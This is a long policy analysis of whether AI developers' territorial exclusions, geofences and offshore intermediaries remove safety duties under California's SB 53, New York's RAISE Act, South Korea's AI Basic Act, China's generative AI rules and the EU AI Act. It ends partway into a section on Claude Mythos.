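# Whether jurisdictional disclaimers let frontier AI capabilities escape safety obligations

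## What jurisdictional disclaimers are and how to judge them

A jurisdictional disclaimer is any statement or measure by which an AI developer declares that its offer excludes a territory. The developer may write the exclusion into a contract, block internet traffic that appears to come from the territory, or deal with people there only through companies registered elsewhere. Companies with similar products exclude different customers. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed that they sell access to their models to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, Chinese technology groups that the Pentagon accuses of links to China's military. The sales were legal. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bars both Chinese companies and their overseas subsidiaries, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* (2026).

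A developer may hope that excluding a territory will free it from the territory's safety rules or prevent people there from getting the model. But a company can escape a country's law while its model still circulates there freely, or keep the model out quite effectively and still owe every duty it owed before.

### Frontier models, dangerous capabilities and safety obligations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, so California's lawmakers used it to define which models their law covers. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Because a fixed threshold will become outdated, the Act requires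 a state department to review each year whether the definition still identifies the most capable models.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause large-scale harm if misused, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The California bill once defined the term, but amendments folded it into the definition of "catastrophic risk", according to a California State Assembly analysis. In the final text, catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's handling of a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A human hacker who uses a model to find flaws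 while staying in charge seems to fall outside that list, so the statutory term is narrower than the everyday one.

The two terms also apply differently across borders. A model keeps its capabilities wherever it goes, whereas a catastrophic risk, as California defines it, arises from a developer developing, storing, using or deploying the model.

Safety obligations are legal duties to evaluate, mitigate, secure or report the risks of a model, and the Californian Act happens to contain all four. A large frontier developer, meaning one whose yearly revenue together with its affiliates' exceeds $500 million, must publish a framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the developer

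- assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk (evaluate),
- applies mitigations on the strength of those assessments (mitigate),
- protects unreleased weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering (secure).

The reporting duty is separate from the framework and also applies to smaller frontier developers. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and if someone faces imminent death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The developer largely sets its own standards in the framework, but the law requires it to comply with what it has published.

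### The clause, the geofence and the offshore intermediary

People use a model in one of two ways. If the model is hosted, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and customers open an account and send requests to those servers. If the weights are downloadable, users can run their own copy on any machine with enough computing power.

A use-territory clause is a licence or contract term that withholds rights from people or uses in named places. For a hosted model, it takes effect when the customer opens an account. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers and their users to follow a separate policy on supported countries and regions when using the service. Customers must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity, and Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes someone is breaking the policy.

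The clause does not block requests by itself, but it can still change users' behaviour. In June 2026 JPMorgan removed Claude from its list of approved models for Hong Kong staff because of the wording of Anthropic's terms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic faces more scrutiny ahead of IPO*, which relays the Financial Times. Goldman Sachs had made a similar move some months earlier. Both banks have large compliance departments and a lot to lose, so they are probably among the users most likely to comply with such a clause.

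A geofence is a technical measure that blocks requests according to the user's apparent location. It can cover a whole model or one function of it. In January 2026, after a backlash over sexualised images of women and children made with the chatbot Grok, the social media platform X announced that it would "geoblock" the generation of images of real people in bikinis and underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as the German broadcaster DW reported. A geofence can be wrong about where a user is, because the developer has to infer the location from signs of where the request comes from. Google has conceded that geographic limits alone will not stop sophisticated actors.

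An offshore intermediary is a subsidiary, reseller, cloud host or relay in a third country that stands between developer and user. It changes who the customer is. A clause or geofence based only on location will allow a request if a Singapore company signs the contract and the traffic comes from Singapore, whoever owns the company. Anthropic's rule on subsidiaries is an attempt to restrict access based on ownership instead. Some intermediaries work with the developer's consent. Others are relay services, which are unofficial resellers that pass users' requests to a model through accounts held elsewhere. Anthropic's terms forbid resale without its express approval.

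A foreign subsidiary is not necessarily offshore in this sense. Anthropic's customers in the European Economic Area contract with an Irish company, so the seller is inside the market it serves.

Downloadable weights weaken all three arrangements, because the developer no longer stands between the user and the model once the copy is made. One example is the licence for Tencent's image generator Hunyuan Image 3.0 (Tencent, 2025). An image generator is not an obvious source of dangerous capabilities, but the same wording could accompany any model. The licence covers the whole world except the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and calls any use in those places "unlicensed and unauthorized". The exclusion extends to outputs, so on its face a picture generated in Japan may not be displayed in France. If a user breaks the terms, Tencent may end the licence, which obliges the user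 to delete the model. But Tencent cannot cut off access as Anthropic can by suspending an account, so it depends on the user to comply or on a court to enforce the terms. A geofence can restrict only the download, and anyone who holds a copy is technically able to become an intermediary by hosting the model for others.

### Arbitrage, evasion and breach of terms

When a capability reaches people whom a disclaimer was supposed to exclude, it matters whether this is a loophole or a violation, because different people have the power to fix each.

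The Singapore sales are regulatory arbitrage, which means lawfully arranging an activity so that a lighter rule, or none, applies to it. US law at the time restricted access to certain cutting-edge models but had no general ban on supplying AI software to Chinese companies. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that the three groups could therefore buy American AI as long as they bought it in the right country. Because such arrangements are legal, a government that dislikes the result has to change the rule.

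Evasion means breaking a rule that applies and hiding the breach. A buyer who used a false identity to reach one of the models that US law restricted would be a clear example. The rule already exists, so the authorities have to detect the breach and enforce the rule.

Breaking a company's terms may or may not involve breaking a law. In June 2026 Anthropic told the US Congress that it believed Alibaba had created around 25,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 28.8 million interactions with Claude. Il Sole 24 Ore noted that Alibaba had not commented. If Anthropic is right, Alibaba broke a contract and tried to hide it. Whether it also evaded a legal control depends on what the law restricted at the time, not on Anthropic's terms.

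The contractual penalties are fairly mild. Anthropic can suspend the account, go to arbitration or seek a court order. But the terms cap each side's liability, except for indemnities, at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. The cap applies only as far as the law permits, which could matter in a case of fraud. Even so, a customer who has paid little has little to fear from a claim for damages, so suspension is probably the penalty that matters most. The terms also forbid customers to provide access to people or places barred by US export law or sanctions. Anyone who evades those laws through an Anthropic account therefore also breaches the contract, though many breaches involve no evasion.

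### Two purposes, and what failure means for each

Some disclaimers help the developer avoid legal exposure in a particular territory. X's geoblock disables the function only where the images are illegal. In the same statement, X announced that it was barring all users from using the Grok account to edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing. A company mainly worried about the harm would presumably want both restrictions to apply to everyone.

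Other disclaimers keep a capability away from users the developer, or its government, considers dangerous. Anthropic has started asking some customers for a government-issued photo ID and a selfie taken on the spot. The technology news site The Information described this as one of a series of steps to keep Anthropic's most advanced AI from people in countries the United States regards as adversaries, such as China, Russia and North Korea.

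Outsiders cannot always tell what a disclaimer is for. Tencent, for example, gives no reason in its licence for the territories it excludes. Purposes also change over time. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld from the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. In the same period, companies released several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does. Five months is a short period, but the findings are consistent with a shift from withholding models to avoid regulation towards withholding them to deny others their capabilities.

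A disclaimer meant to avoid a law fails when a court or regulator decides that the law applies anyway. Leakage, the share of excluded users who still obtain the capability, matters to the developer only if it contributes to that decision. It may matter much more to residents of the excluded jurisdiction, who end up using a model without the protections their own law would have required. The disclaimer can therefore succeed completely for the company and still leave the public worse off.

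A disclaimer meant to deny a capability fails when excluded users still get access. The percentage of users it blocks can mislead, because blocking ninety-nine ordinary users matters little if the hundredth gets through and runs a hacking unit. It also matters what blocked users can get elsewhere. The Information spoke to the co-founder of a Beijing start-up who lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the week after the ID rule arrived, though he was not sure that the rule was the cause. By the end of the weekend he was using OpenAI's equivalent, although OpenAI also prohibits customers located in China. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that a developer can shut someone out without denying them much capability.

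### Three questions to ask of any disclaimer

Three questions separate these issues, and a single arrangement can get a different answer to each:

1. Does the duty lapse in law?
2. Does the capability stay out in fact?
3. Does another duty still cover the model?

Whether the duty lapses depends on the wording of the particular law, and even specialists can be unsure. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS considered it unclear whether the EU's AI Act applied to Claude Mythos at all while Anthropic was giving the model only to selected organisations.

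Whether the capability stays out of a jurisdiction is a factual question, and the answer can change over time. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, estimated that an openly available equivalent follows a new frontier capability by about six months. If that is right, even a perfect exclusion of one model only delays the risk. CEPS sees value in the delay because defenders can use it to prepare, but only if early access extends beyond the large companies that received it first.

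A developer that leaves one legal system is usually still subject to another. The Californian Act defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party, without specifying where that party must be. Some duties apply before anyone outside the company has access. A large developer must assess catastrophic risks from its internal use of a model and normally send the state a summary every three months.

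Suppose such a developer withholds a new hosted model from a country whose safety law binds only companies that sell there, so the local duty no longer applies. Some residents still get access through a relay service. California law still requires the developer to assess the model for catastrophic risk and publish a summary of the results, and any safeguards built into the service also apply to those residents. Their own government is in a weaker position, because incident reports go to an office in California. The developer must also list the languages its model supports, but the Act doesn't specifically require it to test the safeguards in each one.

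## Which facts bring a developer under a safety law

A jurisdictional disclaimer frees a developer from a law only if it removes the law's trigger, the fact that makes the law apply. Refusing to sell in a country removes a trigger based on sale but not one based on how the developer trained the model, and it may or may not remove one based on the model's effects. The trigger in the EU's AI Act is placing a model on the European market, and the trigger in a 2026 US order on access to two Claude models was nationality. California, New York, South Korea and China have each chosen another trigger.

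### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to companies based on what they have built. It defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" (AGORA's copy). The definition has no territorial limit, and the act's $500 million revenue test counts revenue wherever the company earned it. The test also includes affiliates' revenue, so moving the training to a small subsidiary abroad would not lower the total.

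A developer could withdraw its model from every customer in California and still meet the definition. Some duties apply only when a developer releases a model. For example, the developer must provide a transparency report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. But deployment anywhere triggers these duties, so excluding a few territories doesn't avoid them.

The Act requires a developer's transparency report to list "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" of the model, which seems to include a disclaimer limiting where the model may be used. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that advertised its geofence as a safeguard while knowing that it let many excluded users through could violate this rule,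 though that is an inference from the wording and no court has ruled on it.

The California law has no territorial element, but its reach outside the state is still limited. California courts presume that a state statute doesn't apply to conduct wholly outside the state unless the legislature indicates otherwise, and the US Constitution limits which foreign companies those courts can hear cases against. These limits don't help Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which all have their headquarters in California. A Chinese laboratory with no staff, servers or customers in California would have a much better argument that the law doesn't apply to it, and a disclaimer covering California might work.

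The penalties also depend on the developer's size. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident or publish a transparency report. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

New York does require a link to the state. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating, in whole or in part, in New York State. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought its main definitions close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. In principle, a developer could avoid the Act by doing no development in the state, serving nobody there and running nothing there. This would be hard because the Act covers models developed even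 partly in New York, so a single research team in Manhattan might be enough. A developer that left would also lose all its customers in the state, including the banks.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists New York and Illinois among the states that the law has inspired. Each additional state makes it less realistic for an American company to leave the reach of state law.

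### Federal law has not displaced the state acts

By its own terms, SB 53 "shall not apply to the extent that it is preempted" by federal law. A federal statute could therefore end developers' duties under SB 53 without any developer having to exclude anyone.

A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have suspended state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

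The executive branch has also tried to block state AI laws, through a December 2025 executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has opposed each such move, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The group is right on the basic point, because an order to sue does not preempt state law as a federal statute can. After the November midterms, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard was possible. As of early December 2026, the state acts still stand.

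Preemption might not leave the largest developers with fewer duties. The FRONTIER Act would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, while SB 53 doesn't require audits. SB 53 also defers to federal rules in a more limited way than preemption would. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers may then follow that rule instead. A developer that breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53.

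### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has the broadest territorial wording of the four. Article 4 covers conduct abroad that affects the domestic market or users in South Korea, even if the developer has no office, contract or sale there.

Article 32 requires an AI business whose system passes a training-compute threshold to identify, assess and mitigate safety risks throughout the system's life, run a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and rights.

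A company without a Korean address may also have to appoint a domestic representative to deal with the ministry on its behalf. It must do so if it meets any one of the decree's three thresholds: total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), AI-service revenue of 10 billion won, or a million daily users in South Korea. An effects trigger is hard to enforce against a company with no local presence, and the representative gives the ministry someone in the country to hold to account. The sanction is still weak, because the maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (about $20,000) and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

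China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide content services to the public within China, including through a programming interface. They do not cover organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing.

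Article 20 covers services provided from abroad that break Chinese rules. It lets China's internet regulator have the relevant bodies take technical measures against them, which in practice means blocking. A foreign developer can therefore stay outside the rules by not serving the Chinese public, but if it serves them without complying, the state may block its service.

### One release under five laws

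Suppose a company in San Francisco with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a hosted model using 3 × 10^26 operations. In February 2027 it releases the model everywhere except the EU and South Korea. It writes both exclusions into its terms and blocks traffic that appears to come from either place.

| Law | Trigger | Does the exclusion remove it? | Duties that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Training a model above 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | No | Framework, transparency report, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk |
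| New York, RAISE Act | A frontier model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | No | Safety framework, transparency and incident reporting |
| EU, AI Act | Placing the model on the European market | Yes, if the company really supplies nobody there | None while that holds |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Acts abroad that affect the domestic market or users | Unclear | Possibly risk management, reports to the ministry and a domestic representative |
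| China, Interim Measures | Providing a generative AI service to the public in China | No | Content rules, and for some services a security assessment and filing |

The Chinese row is included because "everywhere", taken literally, covers China. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude China, and a company that did the same would remove that trigger too.

South Korea is the difficult case. The company would argue that it affects no Korean users because it has none. But if a Japanese firm builds the model into office software and sells that software in Seoul, Korean users depend on the model's behaviour, and the developer's decisions in San Francisco affect them whether or not it wanted their business. The Act doesn't specify how large or direct an effect has to be, so a regulator could reasonably treat a widely used product differently from use by a few people who got around the block. The disclaimer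 helps the company's case by showing that it tried to have no Korean users, but it doesn't remove a trigger based on effects as it would one based on sale.

The exclusion has therefore freed the company from one of the five laws, and perhaps from a second whose maximum fine is small. The disclaimer does not change the company's duties in California or New York.

### A model can fall outside the law without leaving any territory

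If the company instead trained an equally capable model more efficiently, with 5 × 10^25 operations, the model would not count as a frontier model under California or New York law, and it would fall below the South Korean threshold. The company could sell it in all three places without owing any of the safety duties that those laws attach to frontier models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that these include models that advanced the frontier, and that some took considerably fewer operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

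Applying that statement to SB 53 requires knowing whether Anthropic and California count the same computing power. California's total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) and other material modifications. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the model stays outside the Act. An upgrade that uses another 2 × 10^25 brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the Act covers the upgraded model. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, passed on a clarification by McCandlish that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. It is less clear whether Anthropic adds up the computing power of successive upgrades as the Act does.

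Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, since "most" means its largest models may exceed the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest lines, are above it and that several versions of Opus, the next line down, are below it. But a frontier developer's main duties, which are the framework, the transparency report and the incident reports, cover only its frontier models. The Act encourages developers to report incidents involving other models but doesn't require it.

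SB 53's whistleblower chapter also covers catastrophic dangers from smaller models, because it defines catastrophic risk by reference to foundation models, meaning general-purpose models of any size. A safety employee at a frontier developer who reports such a danger is legally protected from retaliation, even though the company itself had no duty to report it.

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, may widen the gap. A developer could keep a model above the threshold in-house and release a smaller one trained on its outputs. The Act doesn't mention the computing power used to train the larger model. That model would still need risk assessments for internal use, but the public would get no transparency report on the model it was using.

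Outsiders will struggle to tell which models are covered, because AI companies normally keep their training compute secret. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures had a competitive downside. SB 53 partly addresses the problem by requiring California's Department of Technology to consider, in its yearly review of the law's definitions, whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. The first review is due by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to change the compute threshold.

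Anthropic has proposed lowering the 10^26 threshold. McCandlish said that the company called this figure a starting point when it backed SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has argued for 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish also said that reliance on the higher figure had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside regulation. The proposal has some credibility because companies don't often ask for a rule that they expect to burden them more than most of their rivals.

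The investor David Sacks objected that Anthropic's draft federal bill, which uses the 10^25 line, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Sacks is right that a fixed number covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Whether start-ups would carry much of the burden depends on the accompanying size test. Under SB 53, a company with little revenue is exempt from the framework duty however much computing power it uses.

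Better training methods would erode a lower compute threshold too, as Nesov illustrates with rough arithmetic. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are about three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with about 10^26, California's threshold. Another threefold gain would reduce that to about 3 × 10^25. The inputs are guesses, but it is hard to dispute that matching a given model takes less compute as methods improve.

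Measuring capability directly would avoid this, but there is no agreed way to do it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed as a basis for voluntary limits. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan objects that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A statute based on loss alone would miss gains from that stage, whereas SB 53 at least counts the computing power used to produce them.

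The EU's AI Act is more flexible. It defines the most heavily regulated models by their high-impact capabilities and presumes a model has them at 10^25 operations, so a regulator can consider more than the operation count. This makes the territorial exclusion more useful to the company in the example. At 5 × 10^25 operations, the AI Act is the only one of the five laws that would have imposed duties specific to the most capable models, and the EU is one of the two places the company excluded.

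### Most places impose little on the developer

Five laws are a small sample, and they all come from jurisdictions that have legislated. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines nineteen countries, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, and the EU itself. It defines "middle powers" as places that have influence over how companies deploy AI but host no frontier developer.

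Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' publications, accepting only primary texts. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibiting particular uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded a confirmed absence. Outside experts helped check the results for each jurisdiction. The researchers used a model for some of the coding, and they left out defence, national security and voluntary company commitments.

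Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. That percentage is a crude measure of strictness because a line in a national strategy counts as much as a statutory duty. It is more telling that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposed a binding duty on a model developer to evaluate its model. South Korea is in the sample and its Article 32 is binding, but the researchers treat risk assessment and evaluation as separate areas, which probably explains why it doesn't count as an exception.

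Where binding duties existed, they mostly fell on companies that deploy or buy AI, online platforms, and firms that a regulator already supervised. A foreign developer's disclaimer makes little difference to those duties. A bank that builds a product on the developer's model answers to its own regulator whether or not the developer meant to serve the bank's country. The developer has no binding evaluation duty to escape in such a country, so if it excludes that country, it probably does so for another reason.

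This may change, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating too. The sample may also need revisiting. Schwab and colleagues used outside estimates of training compute and California's threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which places host no frontier developer. They therefore counted France and Canada, the homes of Mistral and Cohere, among the middle powers. If companies can now build frontier models below that threshold, a country could host a frontier developer and still be classified as hosting none.

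## Models kept off the European market under the EU AI Act

A developer that never supplies a frontier model in the European Union has none of the AI Act's duties for such models. A genuine jurisdictional disclaimer that is in place from the start can therefore let a developer avoid those duties. The disclaimer becomes less reliable when another company brings the model into Europe, or when the developer makes an exception for a few European customers.

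### What counts as placing a model on the market

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI. It did not change the market trigger or the model duties in Articles 51 to 55, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

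Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose AI models on the market in the Union, wherever those providers have their seat. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as the "first making available" of a model on the Union market. Under Article 3(10), making available means supplying the model for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Recital 97 adds that companies can do this through software libraries, programming interfaces, downloads or physical copies. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law.)

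The definitions set no minimum number of customers. A company that blocks consumers in all 27 member states but sells access to one bank in Paris has placed its model on the market.

A model is also placed on the market only once, so a developer that sells one in Europe for six months and then withdraws it has already met the condition. Article 54 requires the developer's European representative to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the model is placed on the market. A disclaimer therefore does much more to help a developer avoid obligations if it is in place at launch than if it is added later.

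Withholding only the newest version may not avoid the Act's obligations either. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model starts with its large pre-training run, the first and biggest stage of training, and everything the provider later develops from that run counts as the same model. If a company sells version 5.0 in Europe and withholds version 5.1, built from the same run, it has not kept a separate model off the market. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

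### The duties a developer avoids

Articles 51 to 55 take a provider through the following steps:

- **Classification (Article 51).** A model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations of training compute.
- **Notification (Article 52).** The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will.
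- **Documentation (Article 53).** The provider documents the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopts a copyright policy and publishes a summary of the training content.
- **Representation (Article 54).** A provider outside the EU appoints a representative inside it before placing the model on the market.
- **Systemic risk (Article 55).** The provider evaluates the model, including by adversarial testing, assesses and mitigates systemic risks at Union level, reports serious incidents, and secures both the model and the hardware that holds it.

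Some of these duties begin long before launch. The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total compute before pre-training starts, so a notification can be due before the model exists. Farrell (2026) concludes in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that the Act applies from pre-training onwards to models planned for the EU market.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. A developer that doesn't plan to put a model on the European market has nothing to notify, and outsiders will find it hard to prove what it planned. If the developer changes its mind after training, it would presumably have to notify the Commission then, but it would be too late to assess the risks during training.

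A geofence probably won't keep a model from being classified as posing systemic risk once the provider serves anyone in Europe. Article 52(2) lets a provider argue that a model above the compute threshold exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The European Commission does not accept existing or planned mitigations as grounds for that argument, because in its view the model still poses the risks. The Commission would probably also reject the argument from a company that supplied a few vetted European customers and blocked everyone else.

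### The rule on outputs is written for AI systems

Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to some companies that sell nothing in Europe. It covers providers and deployers of AI systems based outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". (A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.) The provision mentions only AI systems, whereas Article 2(1)(a) mentions both systems and models. This difference counts against reading Article 2(1)(c), as people sometimes do, as a general rule that the Act applies to any AI with effects in Europe.

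The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. Models "do not constitute AI systems on their own", according to recital 97, which the European Commission quotes in its FAQ. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, the Claude chatbot is a system, and the trained weights behind it are a model.

Recital 22 gives the reason for the output rule. A German employer could otherwise avoid the Act by sending job applications to a firm in India, which would rank them with an AI system that nobody has sold in Europe and send back the ranking. The recital refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", but the article doesn't mention intent.

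Without that limit, the rule is very broad. *The EU AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives the example of a single piece of AI-generated content produced in the United States and shared on social media in Europe, which could bring the original provider within the Act. The Commission has since said in its transparency guidelines that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use should not alone trigger" the obligations. The firm doubts that this gives providers much certainty. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems suggest that restrictions in usage terms may not be enough to show that a use was unauthorised, and no one has explained what else a provider must do.

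The output rule, however, brings with it only the duties for systems, and this matters more for frontier safety. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI and mark generated content so that software can recognise it. They must avoid the practices the Act bans, and from December 2027 they must meet detailed requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment. None of these duties requires anyone to test whether the underlying model can find and exploit software flaws. Article 55 does require such testing, but it applies to providers of models, and under Article 3(3) a company becomes the provider of a model only by placing it on the market.

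A developer that keeps its model off the European market could therefore have to watermark text that ends up in Europe without having any European duty to evaluate the model that generated it.

### When another company brings the model to Europe

Many frontier models reach users inside products that other companies build. Section 3.1.3 of the Commission's guidelines covers the integration of models into products. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, a developer that puts its own model into its own product and sells that product in the EU has placed the model on the market. If it supplies the model to a company in the EU that builds a product, the developer is the provider of the model and the other company is the provider of the system.

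If a downstream company outside the EU builds a model into a product and later sells it in the EU, the model's developer generally still counts as the provider of the model, even if it never dealt with anyone in Europe. The European Commission makes an exception when the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the downstream company becomes the provider of the model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, notes that the exclusion must also cover integration into AI systems intended for the EU market.

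In an invented example, Alder, a company in California, trains a hosted model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Birch, a company in São Paulo, builds the model into a program that checks software for security flaws. Cedar, a bank in Frankfurt, buys the program from Birch.

| What Alder's contract with Birch excludes | Who owes the model duties in the EU |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Alder |
| Customer accounts in the EU, with no mention of products built on the model | Probably Alder, because the exclusion doesn't cover integration |
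| All distribution and use in the EU, including inside products meant for the EU | Birch |

Birch is the provider of the AI system whichever contract applies, and Cedar is its deployer. Under the strictest contract, Birch has also broken its promise to Alder, but that is a private matter between them. The Act would treat Birch as if it had made a frontier model.

### Whether an integrator can evaluate a model it did not build

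Birch could do part of the job. It can send the model thousands of test requests, hire specialists to attack it, and report incidents involving its own program. But Alder's safeguards would be on during the tests, so Birch might learn little about what the model can do without them. Birch can filter what its own customers ask and receive, but it can't retrain the model.

Birch cannot meet other duties. Article 55 requires the provider to secure the model and its physical infrastructure, and both are in Alder's data centres. Article 53 requires an account of the training process and a summary of the training content, which Birch has never seen. Birch may not even know whether the model took more than 10^25 operations to train, so it can't be sure whether it has to notify the Commission. If Alder had released the weights, Birch could secure its own copy and run much deeper tests, but it would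 still lack the training records.

Slaughter and May sees a similar problem in the Act's rules for high-risk systems, under which a user who substantially modifies a system can become its provider. The firm calls it a "legal fiction" to assume that a user can take over the provider's duties, since many of them depend on knowledge or control that the user lacks. Under those rules, the original provider must at least help the new one. Articles 53 to 55 place no matching duty on a developer that has excluded the EU. Article 53 does require a model's provider to inform the companies that build on it, but Alder stopped being the provider when it excluded Europe, so it does not have to give Birch the help Birch would need to meet the provider's duties.

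The Commission's approach still has merits. Alder told Birch not to sell in Europe, so punishing Alder because Birch did so anyway would be harsh. The approach also leaves someone answerable for the model. Its main practical effect is probably deterrence, since any competent lawyer would advise Birch to stay out of Europe unless Alder agrees to cooperate. But if Birch ignores the advice, Cedar ends up with a model that nobody has evaluated under European law.

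The guidelines also don't make clear how much Alder must do beyond writing the clause. "Clear and unequivocal" describes how a company states an exclusion rather than how it enforces one. If Alder learned that Birch was selling in Frankfurt and renewed the contract anyway, the Commission could reasonably argue that Alder's conduct contradicted the exclusion. A public licence such as Tencent's for Hunyuan raises the same doubt on a larger scale, because the licensor doesn't know who the integrators are.

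### Claude Mythos in Europe

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in early April 2026, tested these rules. Anthropic chose not to release the model publicly because it could find and exploit software flaws. Instead, Anthropic gave selected companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair vulnerabilities in important software first.

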